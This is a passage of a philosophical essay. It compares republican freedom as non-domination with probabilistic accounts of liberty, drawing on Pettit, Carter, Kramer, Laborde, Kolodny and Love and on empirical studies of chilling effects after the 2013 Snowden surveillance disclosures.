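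Republicans can describe the slave in a similar way. He may be less likely to suffer interference than a citizen in a rough district. But his master need only change his mind to interfere with him, whereas the citizen's attacker must also get past the police.

The analogy shows that what could easily happen differs from what is likely to happen, but it doesn't settle whether people should care how easily something could happen apart from how likely it is. Someone choosing between two medicines would take the one less likely to kill her, even if fewer things had to go wrong for that one to kill her.

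Resemblance also gives republicans the wrong answer about the kindest masters. A master who is kind because of lifelong convictions is not much like a lottery ball, since his beliefs, habits and friendships might all have to be different for him to turn cruel. That situation hardly resembles the actual one, so his slave counts as free. Nearness as resemblance is therefore different from probability, but it tends to support Kramer in the cases that matter most to republicans.

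### What agents are able to do

A better answer for republicans is to count every situation in which people keep their actual strength, money, weapons and legal powers and differ only in what they want. The possibility that B is hostile then counts in full, whether the chance of this is one in two hundred or one in a billion. This fits Pettit's bounded probabilism, which discounts only the powers that nobody has yet. It also fits List and Valentini's test, which, as Moen explains, measures nearness by how likely B is to succeed in interfering if he tries.

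It also explains why some contingencies don't matter. A storm could keep A at home, but it wouldn't make her depend on another person's will. Pettit now prefers the old word "independency" because "independence" suggests that a free person depends on nothing at all.

We still have to decide whose wishes to vary. Suppose an officer, C, would stop a hostile B from interfering with A unless C were hostile too. B and C can each be friendly, indifferent or hostile, which gives nine combinations, and A suffers interference only in the one where both are hostile. If each independently has a 0.005 chance of being hostile, the chance that both are is 0.000025.

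If republicans leave this combination out because it is so improbable, they are relying on probability after all. A better reason is that B cannot bring it about merely by changing his own mind, because he also needs C's cooperation. A master can turn cruel without anyone's cooperation, however unlikely he is to do so. Pettit's word "inaccessible" expresses this well, since it concerns what a particular person can bring about by deciding to. But B and C might decide together, a possibility that Dowding pressed in 2011 and other critics have taken up since.

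So the nearness of a possible situation need not depend on how probable it is that someone will want to interfere. But if it depends on what people are able to do, it adds little to Pettit's original idea of power. Someone who doubts that an unused power makes people unfree will also doubt that we should consider situations in which its holder has different wishes, however improbable those wishes are. Robustness makes the republican claim more exact but gives it little independent support. Philosophers also dispute whether a settled good will can itself limit what a person is able to do.

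### The general with the missiles

In 2003, Gerald Gaus devised an example that separates these ideas. A former Soviet general in Ukraine keeps a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because he enjoys maintaining them. He has no wish to fire them, and Gaus has never heard of him. The general is able to launch the missiles, but a launch is improbable, and he would have to be a very different man to order one. Gaus accepts that he was less secure than he thought, but he finds it hard to believe that he became freer when the general gave up his hobby.

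*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021) defends the verdict that Gaus rejects. It argues that the general makes other people less free, whether or not they know about him, because he can interfere at will. The article suggests treating such cases as signs that the institutions protecting people are weak, here because old weapons are poorly controlled and states cooperate too little. But a probabilist would support the same controls, since even a tiny chance of a nuclear launch is worth reducing, so the value of those controls does not show that Gaus was unfree.

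The article also gives up the idea that robustness alone can define freedom. We need to know which possible situations matter, and the article chooses them by appeal to the idea of a free citizen, someone secure from arbitrary power. We can then use robustness as a "litmus test" of whether a country's institutions give its citizens that security. This avoids using probability to choose the situations, but it assumes the republican picture of a free person. Gaus could reply that his free citizen is someone whom nobody is likely to stop.

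## Since 2013: evidence on fear, self-censorship and ingratiation

Gaus had never heard of the general with the missiles, so the general's power could not influence anything Gaus did. Most people who live under someone else's power know about it and change their behavior because of it. Skinner and Pettit both count this change among the evils of domination. Researchers had a good opportunity to measure it in June 2013, when millions of people learned that the American government was monitoring the internet.

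### How unused power changes behaviour

Suppose a worker wants to criticise how her firm is run, and her employer can dismiss her at will. If losing her job would be 100 times as bad for her as speaking out would be good, it is reasonable for her to keep quiet when she thinks the chance of dismissal is more than one in a hundred. So someone with a lot to lose can be silenced by a small chance of dismissal. If all the workers reason this way, the employer never has to dismiss anyone for speaking out.

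She also has to guess what he would dislike. Suppose she has ten complaints and knows that he would dismiss her for one of them, but not which one. She puts the chance of dismissal at one in ten for each complaint, so she keeps all ten to herself. Carter would count the combinations of complaints she could make and still keep her job. If the employer tolerated everything, there would be 1,024, including making none. His objection to one complaint rules out the half that include it. The other 512 are still open to her, but she says nothing, because that is the only option she knows is safe.

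If she cannot find out what he would punish, she can try to make him less inclined to punish anything. She praises his speeches and laughs at his jokes until she thinks her chance of dismissal has fallen below one in a hundred. Pettit used this kind of ingratiation to argue against probabilism, but it is also something people do when they expect it to work.

Lawyers call the deterrence of lawful behaviour a chilling effect. According to *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the leading account of it in 1978. He described it as deterrence that works through fear, risk and uncertainty.

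### Probability, belief and fear

The worker's decision depends on her estimate of the chance of dismissal, which may differ from the real chance. Her fear is distinct from that estimate. A passenger can be terrified of a plane crash despite knowing that one is very unlikely, and a hardened dissident may calmly expect to go to prison.

In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) discusses people whose fear seems out of proportion to the risk. Many young men from racial minorities in the United States and France fear that the police will arrest or even kill them, and many women in London avoid jogging at dusk. The average citizen's chance of being violently attacked is very low. Laborde asks whether these people are unfree because they feel unfree.

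Laborde's answer depends on whether the person who is feared has others' support. A slave's master has law and custom on his side, so his slave is unfree however unlikely the master is to be cruel. A mugger in a well-governed city can't count on anybody's help, so he doesn't dominate the people he might rob. Laborde places two cases between these: the police officer whose colleagues might cover up for him, and the harasser whom a prejudiced court might acquit. Whether they have power over their victims depends on who is around and how those people think. Laborde calls this contingent domination, and holds that it makes people unfree in proportion to the probability that others will help the attacker or look away. Here she follows Pettit's bounded probabilism, because the uncertainty is about whether the attacker has the power at all.

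That probability is hard to measure. Suppose the police stop one in a hundred of a city's residents each year, one in twenty of its young men, and one in five of the young men in a particular district. Someone who belongs to all three groups has three different probabilities of being stopped, and we could keep narrowing the group by clothes or manner until it contained only him. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Laborde concludes that we should start from the estimates of the people who live with the risk, since they know details that the statistics leave out. Many black parents in America teach their children what not to wear, and how to speak and where to put their hands when a police officer stops them. This advice draws on what several generations have learned.

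Laborde accepts such an estimate only if the evidence supports it and is not itself false. Men who believe feminists dominate them are not made unfree by that belief. She also accepts that women may be mistaken if they fear strangers more than violence at home. But where domination is contingent and the estimate meets these conditions, she thinks feeling unfree can be part of being unfree.

Laborde's argument shows that such beliefs are good evidence of unfreedom, but it is less clear that they help to make people unfree. If they did, a newcomer who had not heard that a park is dangerous would count as freer than her neighbours until one of them warned her, and Goodin and Jackson's account of rational fear has the same implication. Laborde accepts a similar result, that a slave who knows his condition is less free than one who does not. Her best reason is that knowledge brings anxiety and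 precautions. A lodger who knows she may have to leave at any time puts off making friends in the area and keeps looking for another room. These are real burdens, but we can count them among the effects of the landlord's power without saying that whoever told the lodger the truth made her less free.

The table compares the verdicts on a worker who would like to speak out, on the assumption that Carter and Kramer's probability concerns what the employer would really do and Goodin and Jackson's concerns what the worker can reasonably fear.

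| Situation | Carter and Kramer | Goodin and Jackson | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer would dismiss her, but she has good reason to think he wouldn't | Much less free | Nearly free | Unfree |
| The law reliably protects her, but convincing false rumours frighten her | Free | Less free | Free |
| He could dismiss her but never would, and she knows it | Nearly free | Nearly free | Unfree |
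| He could dismiss her but never would, and she has good reason to fear that he would | Nearly free | Less free | Unfree |

In the second row Laborde would agree with Pettit, because the worker's evidence is false. If the worker acts on her beliefs, she will speak in the first and third situations and keep quiet in the other two. That pattern matches Goodin and Jackson's account of her freedom, but not Carter and Kramer's or Pettit's. So we cannot infer from people's self-censorship alone how free they are on either of the two main accounts.

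### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. The documents described a programme called PRISM that collected data from companies such as Google and Facebook. Marthews and Tucker (2017) point out in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that surveillance has become much easier to study empirically since the arrival of the internet. Researchers could compare records of what people looked up before and after the disclosures to see whether the news had affected their behaviour.

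In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related words that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. They attracted more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, to see whether views dropped suddenly and whether the trend then changed.

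Views fell immediately by over 30 per cent. Part of this was due to the article on Hamas, which people read in huge numbers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was just under 25 per cent, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 per cent in June 2013, which leaves a drop of roughly 10 percentage points that could be attributed to the disclosures.

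Penney then compared 30 of the articles that 415 internet users had rated most sensitive with articles about domestic security agencies, which he thought less likely to worry readers. After he removed some articles with unusual spikes in views, views of the sensitive articles fell by about 26 per cent and views of the agency articles by about 19 per cent. When he corrected for the fact that each month's figure tends to resemble the last, the falls were 25 and 7 per cent. Views of the sensitive articles therefore fell by 7 percentage points more than views of the agency articles on the first method, and by 18 points more on the second. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by only 2 per cent.

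These results are good evidence that some readers stayed away, but we cannot infer from them how many. Penney counted views rather than people, and he had no comparison group of readers whom the news could not have reached. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have drawn people to articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

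Marthews and Tucker had already found a smaller effect on web searches. According to the abstract of an early version of their study, reproduced by The Living Library, they used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and had independent raters score each term for sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Penney puts the fall at 5 per cent, and *Privacy online*, a post on a researchers' mailing list, gives 4 per cent for 41 countries. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) calls the effect small but definite, and says it is a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Priceonomics adds that Americans did not cut back on embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", although people in other countries did. This suggests that the Americans were worried about the government,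 not their friends.

It isn't surprising that a small risk was enough to deter people. Reading about dirty bombs is legal, and Penney saw no particular reason to expect trouble for it. But most people can easily do without an article on dirty bombs, while a police investigation could ruin their lives. If an investigation would be 10,000 times as bad as reading the article is good, anyone who puts the risk above one in 10,000 will reasonably read something else.

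The NSA had been monitoring the internet before the disclosures, and nothing in these studies suggests that in June it became more likely to act against people who read Wikipedia. Readers were about as free in July as in May by Pettit's criteria, and by Carter's measure if p stands for the real chance, but their beliefs had changed. The studies show that people may censor themselves when they learn of a power over them, but this does not support either account of freedom over the other.

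### Reminders and self-reports

Researchers can prompt people to think about surveillance without waiting for a scandal. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded about half of 255 participants that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to comment on it, like it or share it.

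The reminder had no overall effect. It mainly affected the majority who approved of surveillance or at least tolerated it. After the reminder, they were more willing to speak if they thought most Americans agreed with them, and less willing if they thought most disagreed.

This is hard to explain by fear of punishment, since people who approve of surveillance often say they have nothing to hide. Penney (2022) finds theories of chilling effects as deterrence limited, and proposes that chilling effects are a form of social conformity, in which people who are unsure how to behave follow social norms. On this explanation, the reminder made Stoycheff's participants pay more attention to what others thought of them. But her participants only said what they would do about an imaginary post, and the pattern depends on three factors at once in a fairly small sample, so it would be unwise to rely on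 it until somebody repeats the experiment.

Other studies also rely on self-reports. *Privacy and the Panopticon* (Stoycheff, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined the deterrent effects of online mass surveillance. In *Privacy online*, people told about surveillance said they were less likely to take part in political activities online.

Companies can have a similar effect. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles, mostly without the owners' consent. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a recent book by Penney, cites a survey of over 2,200 American social media users from later that year. Forty-two per cent said the scandal had changed how they behaved on Facebook, and 25 per cent said they now censored their posts. People who say in a survey that they have become more careful may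 not have done so. The legal scholar Daniel Solove noted in 2007 that if we took such statements at face value, anyone could establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but that better evidence is often impossible to get.

Penney's introduction also describes how, in the spring of 2025, US federal authorities detained a permanent resident for taking part in campus protests, and a federal prosecutor threatened to charge anyone who obstructed a government agency. Penney regards these as deliberate attempts to frighten people. However, we cannot tell from these examples of threats how many people kept quiet because of them.

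Another of his cases shows how long the effect can last. In August 2020 dozens of police officers surrounded the flat of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. They did not arrest him, and the charges that followed led to no conviction. Ingram has since moderated his protests and turned down what he called a "dream job". A probabilist can easily explain his caution, since the police have already shown him what they might do.

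### Why a low rate of punishment proves little

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and 990 of them do what the management wants. The other ten defy it, and the management punishes eight of them. It has punished only 0.8 per cent of all employees, but 80 per cent of those who defied it. The first figure alone would make the firm look tolerant.

If the management became harsher, the firm would look even more tolerant. Suppose it now punishes everyone who defies it, and as a result only two people dare to. The share of all employees who are punished falls to 0.2 per cent, while the share of those who defy management who are punished rises to 100 per cent.

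The rate for defiance can also mislead us. Eight out of ten would not be very surprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 45 and 97 per cent. The ten may also be unlike their colleagues. The other 990 would run a risk greater than 80 per cent if the ten were the manager's favourites and expected him to forgive them, and a smaller risk if he had been looking for an excuse to punish those ten in particular.

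When nobody defies the management, we can't observe how often it punishes defiance. A firm that would punish any dissent and a firm whose employees all happen to agree with its manager have both punished nobody. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the firm's rules allow the manager to do, how he has behaved elsewhere, or what the employees say when he can't hear them.

The same is true of a park that women avoid after dark. Few women are attacked there, so the crime figures may make it look safe. A woman deciding whether to run through it needs to know the risk per visit for someone like her, but the fewer women go there, the less evidence she has.

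American courts have often asked for a kind of evidence that tends to be missing when people are afraid. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people who objected to the army's collection of information about civilians argued that it chilled their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court rejected their case because they had not shown any objective harm or "a threat of specific future harm". Penney recounts that the Court cited this decision in 2013 when it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance and called the challengers' fears too speculative.

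A low number of punishments doesn't count against Carter and Kramer's view, since they already rely on the conditional probability. But it makes their measure difficult to apply, because that probability is hardest to estimate where people are most afraid to risk punishment.

### An experiment that would separate the theories

To test whether people respond to power itself, an experimenter would have to vary the power while holding constant how likely people think it is to be used. Neither Penney nor Marthews and Tucker could do this, because Snowden's documents revealed a power and also gave people reason to think someone might use it. Stoycheff's reminder may have done both as well.

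Suppose each participant works for a manager and is due a bonus of £10. In one group, managers may withhold a critic's bonus for any reason. In the other, they must first convince a panel chosen by the participants. The experimenter selects managers by their past decisions so that, in both groups, a participant who criticises the manager has a 5 per cent chance of losing the bonus. She tells the participants this and lets them bet on it, which shows whether they believe her. She then records who criticises the manager, who sends him compliments, and how much participants would pay to move to the other group.

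If the two groups behaved the same way, the perceived probability of interference would be enough to explain what they did. If people with unchecked managers criticised less, or paid to leave, they would be responding to something besides that probability.

People might compliment an unchecked manager in the hope of lowering the 5 per cent chance that he withholds the bonus, which a probabilist would also expect. The experimenter could prevent this by having managers decide about the bonus before they see any compliments. A third group, whose unchecked managers had no chance of withholding the bonus, would come closest to the case of the kindly master, provided the participants believed it.

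Even a clear difference between the groups would not settle what freedom is. People might pay to escape an unchecked manager because they dislike ranking below him, as Kolodny's view suggests, rather than because they feel unfree. But such a difference would count against the claim that the probability of interference explains everything people dislike about being in someone's power.

### What the probability account can explain

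The probability of interference explains a good deal of this behaviour. The worker who keeps her complaints to herself is weighing a risk, and so is the lodger who doesn't make friends in the area. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that her landlord will evict her, she has only about a 54 per cent chance of still living there in a year. Flattery can also be a way to lower a risk, and Carter and Kramer can add that people who have to flatter have lost the option of doing as they like without flattering anyone.

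Fear that exceeds the real danger is different, because it depends on what people believe. If a worker keeps quiet although her employer would never dismiss her, a probabilist who measures freedom by the actual chance of interference has to say that she is almost completely free and is mistaken about the danger. Republicans can answer that unchecked power makes such mistakes hard to avoid, because a worker who relies on her employer's goodwill has no legal rights to look up and must judge the danger from his moods. This is a good point, but a probabilist can accept it as a further reason for legal protection, which lets people know how safe they are as well as making them safer.

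The conformity Stoycheff observed does not clearly support either side. If her participants worried about what other Americans thought of them, they were responding to public opinion, and the government's power only brought it to mind.

Pettit's remaining complaint is the loss of standing. The evidence on self-censorship cannot test this complaint in the case of the kindly master, because the people studied had at least some reason to think that something might happen to them. A slave who was certain that his master would never interfere would have no such reason to watch his words or flatter anyone, so even if he had still lost standing, his behavior might not show it.

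## Since 2015: whether a reliably good will is protection enough

The slave of a kindly master depends on the master's character for protection. Pettit has never accepted that one person's good character could make another person free. But in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) he argued that good character does protect people in other parts of life, because we can rely on a loving or honest person even in very unlikely circumstances. If devotion can make a lover's care robust, it might seem that a master's devotion could do the same for his slave's freedom.

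### Five reasons for leaving someone alone

Suppose Daniel manages the money his sister Clara inherited, and she wants to spend some of it on moving abroad. He could stop her by refusing to release it, but he lets her have it. The table gives five possible explanations and, for each, what would have to change before he refused.

| Why Daniel doesn't interfere | What would lead him to interfere | Who could cause the change | Who could prevent it |
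|---|---|---|---|
| He is in a good mood | A bad mood | Anyone who annoys him | Clara, by humouring him |
| He firmly believes that she should run her own life | A change of heart, or a lapse from his principles | Daniel, or someone who works on him over time | Daniel, and perhaps friends who reason with him |
| Their relatives would think badly of him | Relatives who no longer mind, or a way to hide what he does | The relatives together, or Daniel if he can keep a secret | The relatives, and anyone who would tell them |
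| A court would fine him | Lax enforcement, a new law, or indifference to the fine | Officials, lawmakers, or Daniel himself | Judges, police and voters |
| The bank pays Clara directly and he can't touch the money | Access to the account | The bank, or a court that gives him control | The bank and the court |

If only Daniel's mood protects her, Clara has to keep him cheerful, as in Pettit's argument about ingratiation. If he acts on settled principles, she can stop worrying about what she says at breakfast. In both cases, though, he could refuse her the money on his own and without consequences for himself. Disapproving relatives or a court would penalize him for refusing. If the bank pays Clara directly, she gets the money whatever he wants.

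Good character can be safer than legal protection. Suppose an unprincipled Daniel would refuse with probability 0.3 if nothing deterred him, and the threat of a fine would prevent 99 in 100 of those refusals, leaving a probability of 0.003. A principled Daniel whom no law restrains might refuse with probability 0.0001. On Carter and Kramer's account, Clara's expected loss of freedom is 30 times greater in the first case than in the second. For Pettit, only the law helps to free her from her brother's power.

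Social norms are harder to classify, because they restrain Daniel from outside but depend on what other people think. In *Restating the claims* (2018), a reply to five critics of his book, Pettit recalls an example of students in a drinking club who drink heavily because each wrongly believes that the others would look down on anyone who didn't. A norm of this kind could disappear as soon as people talked honestly. Clara is safer if her relatives sincerely believe that Daniel should leave her alone than if they don't care how he treats her and each only supposes that the others would be shocked if he interfered. In the second case, she is safe only until they tell each other what they think.

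### What love and honesty secure

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit argues that love, honesty and respect have the same structure. Hurley, in a review of the same title, calls them rich goods and explains that each robustly provides a simpler benefit. Friendship provides favour, honesty provides truth-telling, and respect provides non-interference. Someone who tells me the truth because it suits him has not been honest with me, since he would have lied if that had suited him better.

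The benefit need not survive every change. A person who loves me can leave my side to save a stranger's life, and does not love me less if illness prevents them from looking after me. But Pettit thinks their care should survive changes that give them no good reason to withdraw it, however improbable those changes are. He mentions Jack in Oscar Wilde's comedy, whose beloved dislikes his name. Someone who loved me would still care for me if I had a name they disliked.

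Pettit argues that we should care as much about improbable situations as about probable ones because we treat other people's choices differently from natural dangers. We take a vaccine to make an illness less probable, but when a benefit depends on someone else's will, we also want to be secure against that person's weakness, whims, hostility or desire for power. Love provides some of this security by changing how people deliberate, so that a loving partner does not keep calculating whether it is still worth being kind.

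A probabilist can reply that people who never consider withdrawing their care are less likely to withdraw it. Pettit points out that the chance of withdrawal may already be negligible. My partner may be very unlikely to leave me over a new job or weight gain, but I may still be glad that these things are irrelevant to their love.

This is convincing about love, but I may not value love for its security. Hurley imagines a stranger who has undergone conditioning, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, and now does him favours more reliably than his friends do. Hurley would have the robust benefit but no new friend. So a friend's reliability in unlikely situations seems to matter to us largely because it expresses affection. If so, the example of love gives us little reason to think that non-interference is also worth having in situations that will almost certainly never arise.

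### Why Pettit asks for more than a good disposition

Pettit uses different tests for love and freedom. He tests whether someone loves me by imagining changes in our circumstances while their loving disposition stays the same. In *Restating the claims* he allows that this disposition may not be very stable, so a person can love me today and not next year. When he tests whether I am free, he also imagines that other people lose their good dispositions. Daniel might respect Clara's choices whether she moved to Paris or Peru, and whether or not she married, but nothing else would protect her if he lost his respect for her.

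Pettit calls dispositions such as love and honesty "discretionary", because people can give them up with impunity. He had already argued in a 2011 lecture that freedom, respect and dignity come from the way the law constrains other people, and that those people's dispositions are not enough, according to the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *2011 Annual Uehiro Lectures*. Good character still has a role. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2011 Lectures* (2011) reports his view that laws, norms and internal constraints can and should all help to deliver these goods.

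In the 2018 reply, Pettit separates freedom from respect. Daniel respects Clara only if he is disposed to leave her alone and the law also requires him to. Her freedom strictly requires only the legal constraint. People could in principle enjoy robust non-interference even if they all resented being unable to interfere with one another. So a brother who grudgingly obeys a good law can leave Clara free without respecting her, while a devoted brother under no law gives her neither freedom nor respect in Pettit's sense.

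We still need a reason to make the test for freedom stricter than the test for love. One of Pettit's arguments, discussed in Moen's thesis, appeals to the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Pettit doubts that many of us would stay virtuous if it let us commit offences without punishment. He is probably right, but this is a reason to think that good character is less reliable than it looks. It doesn't show that character would be insufficient protection if it were as reliable as the kindly master example supposes.

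Dorothea Gädeke, one of the five critics, makes another argument, drawing on Pettit's earlier work. She holds that respecting people means exchanging reasons with them, which becomes difficult when one person obviously has unchecked power over the other. Suppose Clara asks Daniel whether moving abroad is a good idea. She may wonder whether he is advising her or deciding for her, and he may wonder whether she agrees with him or is only being careful. Pettit accepted the point. But if Clara and Daniel were both certain that Daniel would release the money whatever they said, it is not clear why they couldn't talk honestly.

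Pettit's best argument is that Clara should not have to receive her freedom as a gift. We want love to be a gift, and a law ordering people to love us would defeat the purpose, but we have no similar reason to want permission to move house to be one. This argument does not depend on doubting Daniel, since Clara would owe him thanks even if he were certain to agree. But it concerns her standing in relation to him more than what she can do, so a liberal could accept it without accepting that she is less free.

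### The people who uphold the law

Pettit does not count Daniel's good character as protection because Daniel could lose it, but the judge who would fine him could also lose hers. In his 2023 article, Moen argues, as Kramer had before him, that legal protection always depends on the wills of officials. Pettit replies that citizens must watch officials and resist them when they abuse their power, and that social norms should encourage citizens to do so. But norms can change, so people still depend on one another's wills.

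In chapter 5 of his 2020 thesis, Moen describes how Pettit's institutions are supposed to check one another. Judges, ombudsmen and central banks limit what politicians and private lobbies can do, and the press and the public watch the judges, ombudsmen and bankers. People have a selfish reason to take part, because they want others to think well of them. Pettit and the economist Geoffrey Brennan call this pressure "the intangible hand", and it might lead an official who cared only about his reputation to behave well.

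Pettit therefore relies on external constraints, which give people a reason to behave well whatever their values. Moen accepts that such a system could in theory work without any public spirit, if everybody wrongly believed that everybody else cared about the common good. But he thinks this situation is unlikely to arise and even less likely to last. He agrees with M. Victoria Costa that enough people must actually be virtuous, partly because officials always have some discretion. So in practice the institutions Pettit recommends depend on the kind of good character that he does not count as protection.

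This is a serious difficulty, but Pettit is not simply inconsistent. Daniel can change his own mind, but he can't change the judge's merely by deciding to. Clara therefore depends on somebody's good character with or without the law, but the law keeps her from depending entirely on the character of the person who might interfere with her.

Spreading protection among many people also makes each person's reliability less important. Suppose that any one of ten people could stop Daniel, and that each independently has an even chance of doing so. The chance that nobody stops him is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. If Clara relied instead on a brother she could trust 99 times in 100, he would fail her about ten times as often.

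But the ten may not be independent. A rumour about Clara might turn them all against her at once, just as a change in public opinion can weaken judges, journalists and voters together. Any probabilist would also readily use this calculation.

### Would good norms be enough?

Pettit argues that even if institutions depend on good norms, a society with very good norms would still need institutions, for two reasons. People might disagree about which liberties are basic and how to provide the resources everyone needs to exercise them. And without laws, people would rely on one another's goodwill.

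To support the second reason, Pettit considers Kant's Kingdom of Ends, an ideal community whose members are all morally committed to respecting one another. It would not need a state to keep order. But Pettit holds that without one, weaker members would still be "in the position of dependants, not equals". The strong would leave them alone, but the weaker members would have no enforceable claim to be left alone.

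Moen compares this community to Nowheresville, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined in 1970. Its inhabitants are as kind and virtuous as people can be, but they have no legal rights. Feinberg thought they would lack something important, because rights enable people to make claims on others and to feel like anyone's equal.

Moen replies that Pettit's first reason applies only to societies in which people disagree, as they do in all modern ones. He answers the second with Pettit's own test that a fair law must serve common interests. If everybody knew that laws like those restraining the giant would restrict people without making them meaningfully safer, citizens could reasonably object. The laws would then fail Pettit's test, and enforcing them would itself be uncontrolled interference.

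But Moen assumes that a law protects people only if it makes interference less probable. Pettit could answer that citizens also have a common interest in being able to claim non-interference as a right. If they avow this interest, the law passes his test. Feinberg's example gives this answer some support, since his virtuous people seem to lack the ability to make demands of one another. But it would take a further argument to show that this makes them unfree.

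Even virtuous people may also need law for a practical reason. Moen cites Rawls's view that they might not fully trust one another, and that someone who suspects others of cheating may be tempted to cheat too. A known penalty would reassure everyone. This is a good reason to have laws in any society we are likely to live in, but a probabilist can accept it, because the reassurance makes interference less likely.

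Pettit also recognises that norms can give people power as well as limit it. *Restating the claims* discusses Albert and Beth, an academic couple with children. Under social norms, mothers are expected to devote themselves to children more than fathers are, so Beth puts her career aside while Albert's flourishes. Albert can gain power over her in this way without intending this. A society that relied on norms alone would therefore need ones that protected Beth as well as Albert.

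### Parents and children

Small children depend on their parents' character more completely than Clara depends on Daniel's. A court can remove a child from a violent home, but it can't supervise everyday parenting. In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus (2021) considers what republicans should say about this, using a definition of domination as power that fails to track the interests of the people under it. She argues that parenting as we know it dominates children because parents have so much power over them and the standards for gaining and keeping parental rights are low.

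Gheaus argues that we can't remove all domination from child-rearing without an unacceptable loss of value. Suppose parents had to ask a committee before deciding what their child ate, whom she played with and when she went to bed. The committee would check the parents' power, but they could no longer raise her with any spontaneity, and parents and child might lose some of their closeness. Gheaus concludes that republicanism most likely requires us to minimise children's domination, and she examines other ways of raising children that would avoid the republican objection.

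Her view allows that a good relationship can contain some domination. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that being in another's power is always a sufficient reason to end the relationship, but it fits the idea that domination is one bad thing among others. A republican could say that loving parents dominate their child to some extent, but that the alternatives would be worse for the child.

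The standards Gheaus mentions could protect children in different ways. Stricter standards for becoming a parent would select people of good character, and stricter standards for remaining one would threaten bad parents with losing their children. If domination is power that fails to track children's interests, either kind of standard could plausibly reduce domination. On Pettit's stricter view, selecting parents for good character would make children safer but no less dominated.

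Unlike the kindly master, even the best parents interfere constantly. They stop children from running into the road and make them go to school. A probabilist would have to count this as a loss of negative liberty, however loving the parents were, so we can't use the example to test whether unused power makes people unfree. It does show that even someone who thinks unused power makes people unfree may have good reason to leave some of it in place.

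### Being placed below another person

Feinberg's virtuous people seem to lack standing more than they lack freedom, and standing is central to Kolodny's account. Kolodny (2023) argues that people have a claim that nobody stands above or below them, and that a concern to avoid relations of inferiority drives much of our political thinking. He thinks we need this concern to explain the value of democracy and the rule of law, and the usual objections to paternalism and corruption, because neither freedom nor the fair distribution of goods can explain them on its own.

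Kolodny, in *Replies*, calls concerns with domination an "unstable amalgam" of the wish for insulation from invasion and the objection to inferiority. A slave whose master is practically certain never to interfere hardly needs more insulation. But he is still a slave, so his complaint about inferiority is just as strong.

This would explain why many people think something is badly wrong with the slave's position but are less troubled by the gentle giant, who is much stronger than the villagers but holds no higher rank in their society. Carter could also keep his measure of how free the slave is, and the slave's inferior rank would explain why slavery wrongs him.

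Two people can have power over each other without either outranking the other. Suppose two colleagues of equal standing, Eva and Frank, have each discovered a secret that would ruin the other. Neither knows what the other has discovered, so fear of revenge doesn't restrain them. Both are decent, and the chance that either would reveal the secret is practically zero. By Pettit's criteria, each dominates the other. But neither is the other's inferior, so on Kolodny's account it is hard to see what either could complain about apart from the tiny risk.

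Kolodny's verdict seems more plausible. A republican could say that if Eva found out, she would feel she had been at Frank's mercy all along. She probably would, but that feeling might only be alarm at a danger she hadn't known about. The example gives some reason to think that inferiority explains more of our reaction to slavery than unchecked power does.

According to Pettit, Kolodny is sympathetic to republicans and says they inspired him. He even holds that people who avoid subordination enjoy freedom in a sense close to the republican one, "having no other individual as master". But Kolodny thinks the subordination itself is objectionable. If he is right, laws that made masters harmless would not be enough unless they also ended the relationship in which one person ranks above another.

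### A right that people can violate without interfering

In *The Right to Freedom*, Love (2025) also explains why slavery is wrong without appealing to how many choices a slave has. She starts from Kant's idea that everyone has one innate right, the right to freedom, which is a right to direct one's own will as far as this is consistent with everyone else's right to do the same. Nobody has a right to direct another person's will, so a law against assault takes away no freedom that an attacker has a right to.

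Love still connects the wrong of slavery to freedom, whereas Wendt separated the two altogether when he called slavery an injustice. On her account, people are free in the relevant sense when others respect their right to freedom, so to call a slave unfree is already to say that someone has violated his right. She rejects the attempt, which she finds in both Carter and Pettit, to describe freedom without making moral judgments and then ask why it is valuable.

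She argues that this attempt leads to a dilemma for defenders of negative liberty. If they use moral principles to decide which obstacles count, they face the charge of circularity that Huseynli brought against Nozick and Pettit. If they count every obstacle and measure freedom by the number of choices available, they get results that seem wrong. For example, a patient may have only one promising treatment, but it still matters that she is free to choose it. And a slave might have more choices than he would have had outside slavery, although he seems clearly unfree.

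Carter could accept that freedom to choose a particular treatment matters more than its contribution to total freedom, because he doesn't have to claim that total freedom explains every wrong. Love's dilemma is therefore more damaging to someone who wants one concept of freedom both to measure the total and to explain wrongs.

On Love's account, people can violate the right to freedom both by acts such as assault and by setting up legal relationships such as slavery or indentured servitude. A master wrongs his slave by holding him as a slave, even if he never interferes with him. Reducing the probability of interference to zero would therefore not reduce this wrong, and the master would have to free him. Similarly, I can object to someone's claim to own my house even if I am sure they will never try to move in.

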